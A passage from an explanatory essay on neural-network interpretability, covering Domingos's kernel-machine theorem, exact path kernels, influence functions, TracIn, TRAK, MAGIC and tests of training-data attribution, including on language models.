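One objection is that this isn't strictly a kernel machine, because the coefficients and the constant vary with the query. Domingos's coefficients are averages weighted by similarity to the query, and his constant is the untrained network's output for that query. He acknowledges this in a remark after the proof. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (Incudini, Grossi and colleagues, 2022) restates the theorem with the coefficients and the constant written as functions of the query.

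In the two-weight network, the constant is $0.1x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which varies with the query. The coefficients happen not to vary, because the kernel with A grows in the same proportion for every query with a non-zero $x_1$, and similarly for B. Larger networks generally lack this property.

Suppose that training lasts two units of time, and that the prediction for a training example is too low by 1 in the first unit and by 0.2 in the second. The tangent kernel between this example and query P is 3 in the first unit and 1 in the second. For query Q, it is 1 in the first unit and 3 in the second. The path kernel is 4 for both queries, but the coefficient is 0.8 for P and 0.4 for Q, so the example adds 3.2 to the output for P and 1.6 to the output for Q. Someone who looked only at the path kernel would conclude that the example mattered equally for both queries.

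More generally, if the coefficients and the constant may depend on the query in any way, every function is a "kernel machine", since we can set the coefficients to zero and let the constant be the function. The general form of Domingos's equation is therefore uninformative, and only the particular formula for the coefficients is of interest.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, suggest stopping the proof before Domingos divides the integral into two factors. At any given moment in training, the coefficients are $-L'_i$, which don't depend on the query. The rate at which the network's output changes is therefore exactly a kernel machine, and the trained network is its initial model plus a continuous sum of such machines. I think this is the best way to understand the theorem. It keeps the contribution of each example and avoids a coefficient that is hard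 to interpret, but it gives up a single similarity score for each pair of inputs.

Chen and colleagues tried in 2021 to recover a single kernel by restricting the loss. As Bell and colleagues describe it, their approach requires each $L'_i$ to keep the same sign throughout training. Its size can then move into the kernel,

$$K(x, x_i) = \int |L'_i| \, K_t(x, x_i)\, dt,$$

which leaves only a sign outside. The two-weight network meets the condition. Its coefficients become +1 for A and −1 for B, with kernel values of 0.800 and 0.031.

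Bell and colleagues object that this function isn't a kernel because it isn't symmetric. It weights the similarity by the error on $x_i$ but not by the error on $x$. We can't fix this by including both errors, because we don't know the correct answer for a new query and so can't compute its error.

### Making the equivalence exact

Real training also takes finite steps. Domingos considers gradient flow a good approximation in practice, because the learning rate has to be small for training to work. Courtois and colleagues prove a version for finite steps, with an error at most of the order of the sum of the squared step sizes.

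One large step in the two-weight network, with a learning rate of 0.5, shows where this error comes from. For the input (1, 0), the tangent kernel starts at 0.4 and the prediction is too low by 0.9, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.18. The output actually rises by 0.261, from 0.1 to 0.361. The formula uses the gradient at the start of the step, 0.632, but the gradient grows to 1.202 by the end. Its average over the step is 0.917, and 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.632 × 0.917 gives the correct 0.261.

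Bell and colleagues use the same correction for networks of any size. Between two steps, they move the weights along a straight line from $w_s$ to $w_{s+1}$ and integrate the query's gradient along it. The training examples keep their gradients from the start of the step, because those are the gradients that determined where the weights went. The change in the query's output is then exactly

$$-\epsilon \sum_i L'_i \;\, \bar{g}_s(x) \cdot g_s(x_i),$$

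where $g_s(x_i)$ is the example's gradient at the start of step $s$ and $\bar{g}_s(x)$ is the query's average gradient along the line.

This score isn't symmetric either, because it treats the query and the training example differently. The solution is to make two copies of every possible input, one labelled as a training point and the other as a test point. A training point always uses its gradient from the start of the step, while a test point uses its gradient as it changes along the line. With these labels, the score is a dot product of two feature vectors, so it is symmetric and positive semi-definite. Bell and colleagues call it the exact path kernel.

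The labels reduce readability because the same photograph counts as two different points depending on whether it is a stored example or a query. The gap between these two treatments measures how far each training step departs from gradient flow. Bell and colleagues also note that the representation need not be continuous.

So far, the result is a separate kernel machine for each step, with coefficients $-\epsilon L'_i$ that may change from step to step. To merge them into one, Bell and colleagues need $L'_i$ to stay constant throughout training. They achieve this by moving the boundary between the model and the loss. A classification network normally computes raw scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities, and the usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. If we count the log-softmax as part of the model, the model outputs log-probabilities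 and the loss is minus the log-probability of the correct class. The derivative of the loss with respect to these outputs is then −1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, at every step.

As a result, all stored examples have equal coefficients, but the network's errors still affect how much each example contributes because they are now inside the kernel. With two classes, the gradient of the log-probability equals the gradient of the raw score times one minus the probability of the correct class. If two examples have equally large raw gradients, one whose correct class gets probability 0.5 therefore counts fifty times as much in that step as one whose correct class gets 0.99. Chen's version also put the errors inside the similarity score, and the exact path kernel does so while remaining symmetric.

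Squared error doesn't work this way, because its derivative is the prediction error, which changes as the network learns. Linear models are an exception because their tangent kernel is the same at every step, so we can add up the changing coefficients. Courtois and colleagues confirm that the formula is exact in this case, even for finite steps.

Bell and colleagues remove the constant $b$'s dependence on the query by setting all the weights in the last layer to zero before training, so that every class starts with the same probability for every input. Setting all the weights in the whole network to zero can prevent learning. In the two-weight network, for example, the gradient $(2v_1 x_1, 2v_2 x_2)$ would be zero and the weights would never move. If the last layer starts from random values, treating $b$ as constant makes the representation approximate, with an error no larger than the variation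 in the initial outputs.

### Tests of the exact path kernel

Bell and colleagues first tested their result on artificial data with 100 dimensions and three classes, each a cloud of points around a different centre. They trained a network with one hidden layer on all the training data at every step, and approximated the integral within each step using 100 points. The kernel machine reproduced the network's outputs to machine precision.

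Bell and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and varied the number of integration points per training step. With one point, which corresponds to the earlier path-kernel formulas, the kernel machine's predictions did not match the network's well. The match improved with 10 points, and they used 200 for an accurate result. They show this in plots without error figures, but the pattern supports their claim that finite steps matter in ordinary training.

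The calculation requires a lot of computation and storage. It needs a saved copy of the weights from every training step. For each copy, the algorithm computes the gradient of every output for every training example, and then the query's gradient at up to 200 points along the step. For a network with 100,000 weights and ten outputs, trained on 60,000 images, the training gradients for one step would consist of 60 billion numbers, or 240 gigabytes at four bytes each. Bell and colleagues avoid storing these gradients by recomputing them when needed. They describe the method as tractable for small convolutional networks, which are far smaller than language models with billions of weights.

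### What exactness buys

An exact equivalence removes the usual worry that a surrogate model might behave differently from the network on an input nobody checked. The exact path kernel gives the network's output for every query, including those the network gets wrong. If a scan model misses a tumour, the contributions add up to that mistaken output. With an imperfect surrogate, we could never be sure whether we were explaining the network's mistake or the surrogate's.

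However, exactness doesn't single out one explanation because, as Bell and colleagues point out, the kernel isn't unique. Many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and training paths through different families of settings can have different kernels. Even for a single training run, we choose to connect consecutive steps with a straight line. We could instead change the weights one at a time, and the resulting kernel machine would have the same outputs.

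This choice of path can change how much credit each example gets. Suppose that a model's output for some query is the product of two weights, both equal to 1. In one training step, example P raises the first weight to 2 and example Q raises the second weight to 2, so the output rises from 1 to 4. Along the straight line, P and Q each contribute 1.5. If we change the first weight before the second, P contributes 1 and Q contributes 2. Reversing the order swaps these amounts. All three splits are exact, since each adds up to the full increase of 3. The straight line is a natural choice because it treats the weights alike, but the network's behaviour doesn't require it.

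An example's exact contribution also needn't equal the change in output from removing that example and retraining. If we add a second copy of A to the training data of the two-weight network and again stop when $v_1^2$ reaches 0.9, each copy contributes 0.4 to the output for (1, 1). But if we remove one copy and retrain, the output changes by only about 0.01, because the remaining copy then contributes nearly as much as the two did together. The contributions describe the training run that took place and can be a poor guide to what would have happened with different data.

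### Reading the kernels of small networks

Even if the kernel is exact, people may not be able to make sense of its similarity scores. Bell and colleagues examined their kernel on the three-class data and found that it lacked most of the properties people usually want when they choose a kernel. The scores did not follow Euclidean distance from the query. In most directions, they became higher and more stable further from the training data, whereas a Gaussian kernel's scores would have fallen towards zero. Some examples near the boundaries between classes counted for more than others in their class. Bell and colleagues explain that late in training, only the examples the network still gets wrong produce sizeable gradients.

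Courtois and colleagues had more encouraging results with the ordinary tangent kernel at the end of training. They used a small network with ten neurons in each hidden layer and 1,024 training points in most of their tests. One task was to distinguish points on a circle from points well inside it. The network classified every training point correctly, and the points most similar to a query under the kernel were much the same as its nearest neighbours in the plane. In another task, where a straight line separated the classes, most of a query's closest neighbours under the kernel shared its label. For problems like these, we can check by eye which points the kernel treats as similar.

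Courtois and colleagues also asked whether gradient space contains what the network needs for its decisions. When a network's last layer is linear, the gradient with respect to that layer's weights is the list of activations that feed into it. Gradient space therefore includes the last hidden layer, and the network's output is a linear function of the gradient features. In the circle task, a support vector machine (a standard kernel machine for classification) failed when trained on the raw points but succeeded perfectly when trained on the gradients. This supports Domingos's claim that gradient space is a good space for comparing examples. But it is also much larger than the original space, with 151 coordinates for each point in the circle task instead of two.

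The network was harder to interpret on a third task. The input was a row of 64 positions, two of them marked, and the network had to decide whether the centre lay between the marks. It classified all 2,016 possible inputs correctly. Under the kernel, the inputs most similar to a query were those that shared exactly one of its marks. Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to work out from this how the network separated the classes. A two-dimensional map of the gradient features helped more, because it showed separate groups for inputs with both marks on the left, both on the right, and one on each side. The researchers expected the difficulty to increase with the dimension of the input, and doubted that the approach would work for images. Their evidence therefore supports Domingos on small problems, where a new way to read the network was least needed.

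### Mini-batches, momentum and Adam

Most networks learn from a different random batch of examples at each step, and their optimisers do more than follow the current gradient. Domingos handled random batches by counting an example only when it is in the current batch, but left other variants of gradient descent as an open problem. Bell and colleagues argue that their exact representation extends to random batches and to other methods that use only first derivatives, but their experiments used the whole training set at every step.

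*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends Domingos's theorem to several widely used optimisers. Its formulas give the network's expected output, averaged over all the random batches that training might have drawn. The remaining error is proportional to the learning rate for plain stochastic gradient descent, but shrinks only with the square root of the learning rate for Adam, one of the most common optimisers.

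The choice of optimiser changes how the formula measures similarity between examples. Momentum carries earlier gradients forward with gradually decreasing strength, so the formula compares the query's gradient at the current training step with an example's gradient from an earlier one. Swapping the two inputs can change the result, so this comparison isn't strictly a kernel. RMSprop and Adam scale down updates to weights whose gradients have been large or erratic, so those weights count for less in the comparison. Domingos's claim that the network determines the right space for comparing examples therefore needs qualifying, because the space also depends on the optimiser.

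These theorems assume a smooth network. If a network uses the common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero, the theorems apply only within regions where the same neurons stay active. Courtois and colleagues list several smooth alternatives that researchers also use.

A follow-up paper, *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026), works out the next level of corrections. The finite step size adds a term that compares the gradients of the query and each example, giving more weight to directions in which the loss curves sharply. Random batches add another term, which combines the noise in the batches with the curvature of the network's output at the query. Unlike the rest of the formula, this noise term doesn't compare the query with individual training examples. It gets larger as the batches get smaller, so some of the prediction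 then comes from the randomness of training rather than from any example.

Lecture slides by Morel (2026), *An Interpolation Perspective on Neural Network Generalization*, report numerical checks of these formulas. The original formula's error shrank in proportion to the learning rate, and the corrected formula's error shrank in proportion to the square of the learning rate. The slides also give a bound on how far a single training run is likely to stray from the average. This matters for explanation because people want to understand the predictions of the particular network they use, not the average of all the networks that training could have produced.

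### Whether a kernel machine can extrapolate

If the theorem makes networks more readable, it should help us predict when they will fail. Domingos thinks the theorem explains why networks can become unreliable as a query moves away from the nearest training example, since many kernel methods do the same in high-dimensional spaces. Morel describes training as memory, in which a network stores its errors along the path its weights take and retrieves them through the kernel.

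Courtois and colleagues tested this idea by training a U-Net, a common type of image-processing network, to fill in the outline of a shape. The task has a simple general solution, which is to scan each row from left to right and switch between "outside" and "inside" at every crossing of the outline. After the network had trained on 10,000 shapes, its filled areas overlapped with the correct ones by 99.8% on new shapes of the same kind. On a much more complicated shape, the overlap was 51%, so the network had evidently not learned the general rule.

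They then built a network for the one-dimensional version of the task, with an architecture that could carry out the rule exactly. Narrow versions never learned the rule unless training started very close to the solution, but versions at least four times as wide as the minimum did learn it. A wide network trained on rows with ten marks had an error of about one in ten million on rows with twenty. Small changes to the architecture, such as a larger filter in one layer, prevented this.

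The abstract of the journal version, *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2023), states that the experiments found no ability to extrapolate beyond the training domain, even when a network's structure would allow it. This claim is too strong if it includes the one-dimensional network, which did extrapolate.

Treating these failures as evidence for Domingos's interpretation is also a problem, because his theorem applies to every smooth model trained by gradient flow, including those that extrapolate perfectly. The one-weight model from earlier, $3x$, is exactly a kernel machine, and if the true rule is "multiply by three", it is right for an input of a million. Its kernel is ordinary multiplication, which doesn't fade with distance. Whether a kernel machine extrapolates depends on its kernel, so knowing that a network is a kernel machine isn't enough to determine whether it extrapolates.

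Examining the particular network's kernel is more useful. Guo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the error left after training lies almost entirely in the part of the target function that the network's final tangent kernel can't represent. For instance, the two-weight network's kernel shows that the network can't learn a rule that depends on the product of its inputs. But the proof averages the loss over all possible inputs, not over a finite training set, so it doesn't cover errors caused by having too few examples.

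Morel's slides give examples of such an examination. A network that had learned only the digits 0 to 4 placed them in well-separated groups in gradient space, while the digits 5 to 9, which it had never seen, formed no distinct groups. In another test, a network trained on handwritten digits classified 77 of 100 printed ones correctly. Bell's dissertation, *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024), uses a generalised form of the exact path kernel to detect unfamiliar inputs, comparing the gradients of digits with those of pictures of clothing. A warning that a scan is unfamiliar would be valuable to the clinic, and producing one doesn't require knowing which properties of the scan the network uses.

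## The case that training examples explain predictions well enough

People who want to correct a deployed model's mistake may not need to know what any feature means if they can find the training examples that led to the mistake. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, argue that we can understand a model better by looking at how its training data produced it.

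Domingos's theorem splits a prediction into contributions from training examples, but the exact version needs the weights from every training step. Several other methods need fewer computing resources, and researchers have tested some of them by removing examples and retraining the network, which is a harder test than asking whether the examples look relevant.

### What the examples are good for

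Koh and Liang trained a model on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. They had deliberately removed most of the children who did not return, leaving four children, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Its weights didn't make the cause clear, even though each belonged to a named input such as age or a test result, because 14 of the 127 inputs had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang measured how much each training patient influenced one of the mistakes, the four children each had 30 to 40 times the influence of the next most influential patient.

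This is a good case for the approach because the examples helped more than the weights, even though the model was simple and its features had names.

*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes an animal-recognition network that mistook 12 antelopes for deer. For all 12, the training images that counted most against "antelope" included the same four pictures. Each showed antelopes with a larger animal, such as an elephant, but was labelled only as the larger animal, so the network had learned to suppress "antelope" in such scenes. Yeh and colleagues suggest cleaning the data or allowing several labels per image, neither of which requires finding an antelope feature inside the network.

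The most common use of tracing predictions to training examples is finding wrong labels. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails, then ranked the emails by how much each one influenced the model's loss on that same email. Checking the emails in this order would have found the errors faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

Attackers can use the same scores. Koh and Liang made a dog-or-fish classifier get a chosen test image wrong in 335 of 591 cases by changing a single training image in ways people can't see. With ten altered images per target, they succeeded in all but one case. They point out that developers can also use the scores to measure how vulnerable a model is to this kind of attack.

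### Representer points

The simplest method applies to a network's last layer. Let $h(x)$ be the activations that feed into that layer and $\theta$ its weights, so that the output is $f(x) = \theta \cdot h(x)$. Yeh and colleagues add a penalty $\lambda \|\theta\|^2$ to the average training loss, which discourages large weights. When training has settled, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is zero:

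$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L'_i\, h(x_i) + 2\lambda\theta = 0.$$

As before, $L'_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction for $x_i$. Solving for $\theta$ and substituting it into the output gives

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\, h(x_i) \cdot h(x), \qquad a_i = -\frac{L'_i}{2\lambda n}.$$

This is a kernel machine in the strict sense, because the coefficients are the same for every query and the kernel is an ordinary dot product. It also requires no record of the training path. The penalty is essential, because without it a network that fitted every example perfectly would have $L'_i = 0$ for all $i$, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

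Most networks don't meet the condition exactly, so Yeh and colleagues retrain a trained network's last layer, with the penalty, to imitate the original outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation between the sum and the original output was almost 1. After seven seconds of retraining, they could score all the training images for a query in a tenth of a second.

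The sum is exact for the retrained network, which could differ from the original. The larger limitation, which *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) also mentions, is that the method uses only the final layer's representation. Suppose that training on one scan greatly helped the clinic's network learn to detect ragged edges. The formula leaves out that scan's effect on $h$ because it treats $h$ as fixed.

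### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

Koh and Liang ask what would happen if we removed one training example $z$ and trained again. Their estimate of the resulting change in the loss on a test example $z'$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z') \cdot H^{-1} \nabla L(z),$$

with all gradients taken at the trained weights. $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average training loss. It records how steeply the loss curves in each direction.

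At the minimum of the loss, the training examples' pulls on the weights cancel out. If we remove one example, the weights move until the remaining pulls balance again. They don't move far in a direction where the loss curves steeply, because many other examples pull them back. The inverse Hessian converts the removed example's pull into a movement of the weights.

For example, a simplified version of the hospital model could have one weight for children and one for adults, each fitted to that group's rate of return, with half the squared error as the loss. Three of the four children returned, so the children's weight is 0.75. Only 4 of the 20,000 patients affect this weight, so the curvature is 4/20,000 and its inverse is 5,000. The one child who did not return has a gradient of 0.75, so the estimated change in the weight from removing that child is 0.75 × 5,000/20,000, or 0.19. Removing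 an adult with the same error would change the adults' weight by an estimated 0.00004 or so.

The estimate puts the children's new weight at 0.94, but retraining would give exactly 1, because all three remaining children returned. Influence functions calculate the effect of reducing an example's importance by an infinitely small amount, then extend that effect in a straight line to full removal. The resulting error is small when the example is one of thousands like it.

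For a network with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing it out by approximating the product of $H^{-1}$ and the test example's gradient, which they compare with the gradient of each training example. They also assume that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. This is rarely true of a deep network, so they add a "damping" term to $H$ to make it behave as if it were.

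The gradient of the loss is $L'$ times the gradient of the output. So without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be the tangent kernel at the end of training, multiplied by the errors on both examples. Influence functions therefore compare gradients as the kernel machines do, but $H^{-1}$ adjusts the comparison for how much changing the weights would raise the loss on the other training data.

### TracIn, a coarse version of the path kernel

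Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, look at the training run that took place instead of imagining another one. Their method, TracIn, adds up how much each use of a training example reduced the loss on the query. The practical version uses only a few saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_c \eta_c\, \nabla L_c(z) \cdot \nabla L_c(z'),$$

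where $\eta_c$ is the learning rate at checkpoint $c$. We can rewrite each term as $\eta_c\, L'_c(z)\, L'_c(z')\, K_c(x, x')$, with $K_c$ the tangent kernel at that checkpoint. TracIn therefore replaces the integral of $-L'_i K_t$ in Domingos's theorem with a sum over checkpoints, and multiplies by the query's own error because it tracks the loss rather than the output.

The two-weight network from earlier shows how much the choice of checkpoints matters. Example A contributed 0.800 to the output for the query (1, 1). If we save the weights at the end of each quarter of training and use each copy to represent its quarter, the estimate is 0.79. If we use only the final weights, it is 0.40, because the error on A had nearly vanished by then. Barez and colleagues warn that relying on selected checkpoints can reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of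 training matched the full calculation better than the last one.

"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" tested TracIn by changing 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranking each image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and representer points. All three methods used only the last layer in this test.

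TracIn can also reveal misleading associations in the data. One text classifier correctly classified an article about Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president, as being about an office-holder. The training articles that counted most against this prediction were about artists with links to politics, including a pop singer who was also a politician.

### TRAK and random projection

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) explicitly treats the network as a kernel machine. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the trained weights, so that a small change in the weights changes the output by the dot product of that change and the gradient $g(x)$. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and statisticians have long known how to estimate the effect of removing a training example from a logistic regression.

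The difficulty is the size of the gradients, which fill two terabytes for a network with 10 million weights and 50,000 training examples. Park and colleagues multiply each gradient $g(x)$ by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter vector, $\phi(x) = P^\top g(x)$. With high probability, this approximately preserves the dot products between gradients, and the method uses only these dot products. With 4,000 numbers per example, the shorter vectors would take up 0.8 gigabytes.

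The score of training example $i$ for a query is then

$$\tau_i = \phi(x) \cdot (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi(x_i)\,(1 - p_i).$$

The rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of all the training examples, and $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer for example $i$. The inverse matrix replaces the inverse Hessian, and the last factor gives more weight to examples with low $p_i$. Park and colleagues average over several networks trained on random parts of the data and set the smallest scores to zero.

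Each coordinate of $\phi$ is a random mixture of all the weights, so nobody could read a feature from it. TRAK computes its scores from this unreadable representation, which makes it an especially clear example of explaining predictions without features.

### Checking the scores by retraining

A list of plausible training examples isn't enough to explain a prediction, because examples that look relevant may have had little effect on it. Park and colleagues studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. For one test image, the training image the model placed closest to it showed a polar bear but had a negative TRAK score. For each of 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data, and retrained the model. The similarity between the target image and its caption fell by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400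 nearest neighbours lowered it by only 0.11, and removing the examples selected using TracIn had no significant effect.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) also separate the two questions in *The Loss Kernel*. Their kernel measures whether the losses on two inputs rise and fall together when the weights change slightly. This indicates whether the network treats the inputs alike, but it does not show where a prediction came from.

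The standard retraining test is the linear datamodeling score. The tester trains new networks on many random subsets of the data and records each network's output for a query. The predicted output for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in it. The test result is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, with this correlation averaged over many queries.

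Suppose that three training examples have scores of 3, 1 and −2. The predictions for the three possible pairs are 4, 1 and −1. If networks trained on those pairs give outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the rank correlation is 1 because the order is right. The test ignores the scale of the predictions. It also assumes that the effects of examples add up, which fails for near copies, like the two copies of example A earlier.

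Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and trained five networks on each to average out randomness. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored about 0.36 when it used 100 trained networks, roughly as good as "datamodels", which fit the scores directly to the outputs of tens of thousands of retrained networks. Across the datasets they tried, TRAK needed less than a hundredth of the computation that datamodels did.

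The scores from TracIn and influence functions had correlations of 0.00 and 0.03 with those from datamodels, much lower than TRAK's 0.26. So TracIn can be good at finding wrong labels and still be almost useless for identifying which examples a particular prediction depends on. I think this is because finding a wrong label only requires detecting that an example is unusual, whereas explaining a prediction requires picking out the right examples from thousands of ordinary ones.

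### Why influence functions failed the test

Koh and Liang had reported good agreement with retraining, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss in a small convolutional network with 2,616 weights. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the estimates were fairly accurate only in shallow networks. In very deep and wide networks, such as ResNet-50, they were often wrong, and their quality depended on details such as the architecture and the choice of test example.

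Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five causes. Two are errors from the straight-line estimate and the approximate handling of the Hessian, and both were small in their experiments. The other three arise because influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining without the example. They describe a network that continues from its trained weights, while retraining usually starts afresh. The damping term holds the weights near their current values. And because most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, part of the change after retraining comes from further training, not from the missing example.

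Bae and colleagues defined the question that influence functions do answer. Starting from the trained network, we increase the loss on one example while keeping the weights and the predictions for the training data close to what they were. They call the result the proximal Bregman response function. For networks trained on handwritten digits, influence functions had these rank correlations with each kind of ground truth:

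| Network | Retrained from the start | Retrained from trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the individual figures are imprecise, but the contrast between the first and last columns is clear. The contrast may also help explain Koh and Liang's 0.86, since they started retraining their convolutional network from its already trained weights.

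Whether influence functions are still useful depends on what the user wants. Bae and colleagues show that the proximal version is good enough for finding mislabelled examples, so the clinic could use it to decide which scans to check. But if a patient withdrew consent and the clinic wanted to know how a new model trained without that patient's scan would behave, influence functions would be almost no help, judging by the first column.

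### Following the whole training run

Some of the error in these tests comes from randomness. Two networks trained on the same data with different starting weights can give different outputs, and no score for training examples can predict that difference. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) therefore fix the starting weights and the order of the data, and ask how that same network would have turned out with different data.

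The method gives every training example an importance of 1 and calculates how a small change in each importance would affect the final output. It works backwards from the trained network. At each training step, it uses the chain rule to find how the examples in that batch affected the output through that step, and how the output depended on the weights just before it. Summing each example's effects over all steps gives the exact influence function, without assuming that training reached a minimum.

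The two-weight network shows how this differs from adding up contributions. If we train for the same length of time but give example A 10% less importance, the output for (1, 1) falls by 0.047. A tenth of A's contribution is 0.080, which overestimates the fall because reducing A's importance leaves a larger error for later training to correct. The exact influence function takes this into account and predicts a fall of 0.040. But if we remove A completely, it predicts a fall of 0.40, which is half the actual fall of 0.80.

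In real networks, removing a small part of the data had very predictable effects. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the examples from CIFAR-10, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, while earlier methods reached about 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also correctly predicted the absolute size of the effects. Its predictions became less accurate as the share of removed data rose to 20%.

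This is the strongest evidence that data attribution can be faithful to a deep network. It shows that attribution scores are not inherently unreliable, at least for small changes to the data.

The method requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in an example's importance have steady effects, and ordinary training procedures often need to be modified first. Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a CIFAR-10 network, a query takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, which the clinic could easily spend on a missed tumour. But the developer of a large language model could not repeat its training several times to explain one answer.

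### Language models

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) first applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights, using an approximation to the Hessian called EK-FAC. In larger models, the influential texts were related to the query more abstractly, and texts in one language could influence outputs in another. But reversing the order of key phrases reduced their influence to nearly zero. These findings suggested that influence functions were a promising way to study what language models learn, but did not show that the scores predict the effects of retraining.

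Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

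Results have also been disappointing when these methods are used to find the source of a fact. In Park and colleagues' experiments with mT5, a small language model, TRAK was much better than TracIn at finding training texts that stated a fact, but BM25, a standard keyword search, beat both. When they retrained the model without the texts each method had chosen, accuracy on the facts fell by 34% for TRAK and 10% for BM25. Removing the texts that stated the facts lowered it by only 12%. A text that supports an answer may therefore not be one that caused the model to give it. For example, a model might learn from a sentence about Bulgarians to call someone from Korea "Korean".

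In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a more controlled test. They trained small GPT-2-style models twice, once on a full set of texts and once without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, so that the missing sentences were the likely cause of the error. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences were among the removed ones.

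The results varied widely. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten belonged to the group. For reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, whereas keyword search achieved 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia.

Many of the other sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". With facts, 66% of the Wikipedia model's top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. This may partly reflect how the model learned. Removing the supporting sentences for all the facts lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model must have got many of its correct answers from less direct evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues used small models and trained each only once, so the figures may not carry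 over to current systems.

Results for larger models are also mixed. In models with 7 and 35 billion weights, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that the 500 most influential texts included support for a fact in only 30–55% of cases, according to Sindlinger and colleagues.

Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe a possible improvement. Scores based on the loss tended to pick out texts related to general concepts in the query and miss the specific trait the researchers were studying. Scores based on a measure of the trait itself recovered it more directly. But someone has to specify the trait first, which gives up part of the advantage of leaving features unnamed.

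## The case that these forms leave the learned features unexplained

We can trace a prediction to training examples without knowing which properties of the input the network used. This weakens the claim that rewriting a network as a kernel machine makes it much easier to interpret, though defenders of the kernel view can answer some versions of the objection better than others.

### The obscurity moves into the kernel

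The tangent kernel is a dot product over all of a network's weights, and we can write it out one layer at a time. Suppose that a layer multiplies activations $h$ by its weights and adds constants. Let $\delta$ list how much the network's output would change if we nudged each of the resulting sums. For a layer that connects every activation to every sum, the layer's share of the kernel is

$$\big(\delta(x) \cdot \delta(x')\big)\,\big(h(x) \cdot h(x') + 1\big),$$

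where the 1 comes from the constants. The whole kernel is the total over all layers. Two scans therefore get a high score if their activations point in similar directions and the output depends on those activations in similar ways. But these are the activations that people couldn't read in the first place. Someone who wants to know why two scans count as similar has to find out what the activations represent, which was the original problem.

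The rest of the kernel machine doesn't explain the learned features either. Domingos notes that his theorem also holds if we move the errors into the kernel, which makes the kernel asymmetric and gives every example the same coefficient, −1. In the exact version by Bell and colleagues, the coefficients depend only on the learning rate and the labels, both known before training starts.

Suppose two clinics train networks of the same design on the same scans with the same learning rate. Because the random starting weights differ, one network learns to detect ragged edges, which makes it useful, and the other learns to detect a hospital's stamp, which makes it dangerous. The exact kernel machines for these networks have the same stored scans, coefficients and constant, and differ only in their kernels.

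Bell and colleagues concede both halves of this argument. They write that "parameters are intrinsically difficult to interpret", and that the kernel's mapping and inner product represent "nearly all of the information used by the network". They also found that most contributions to a prediction reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation. They take this to support the idea that a network mostly learns to transform its data so that a trivial calculation can then give the answer. If so, an account that doesn't explain the transformation omits most of what the network does.

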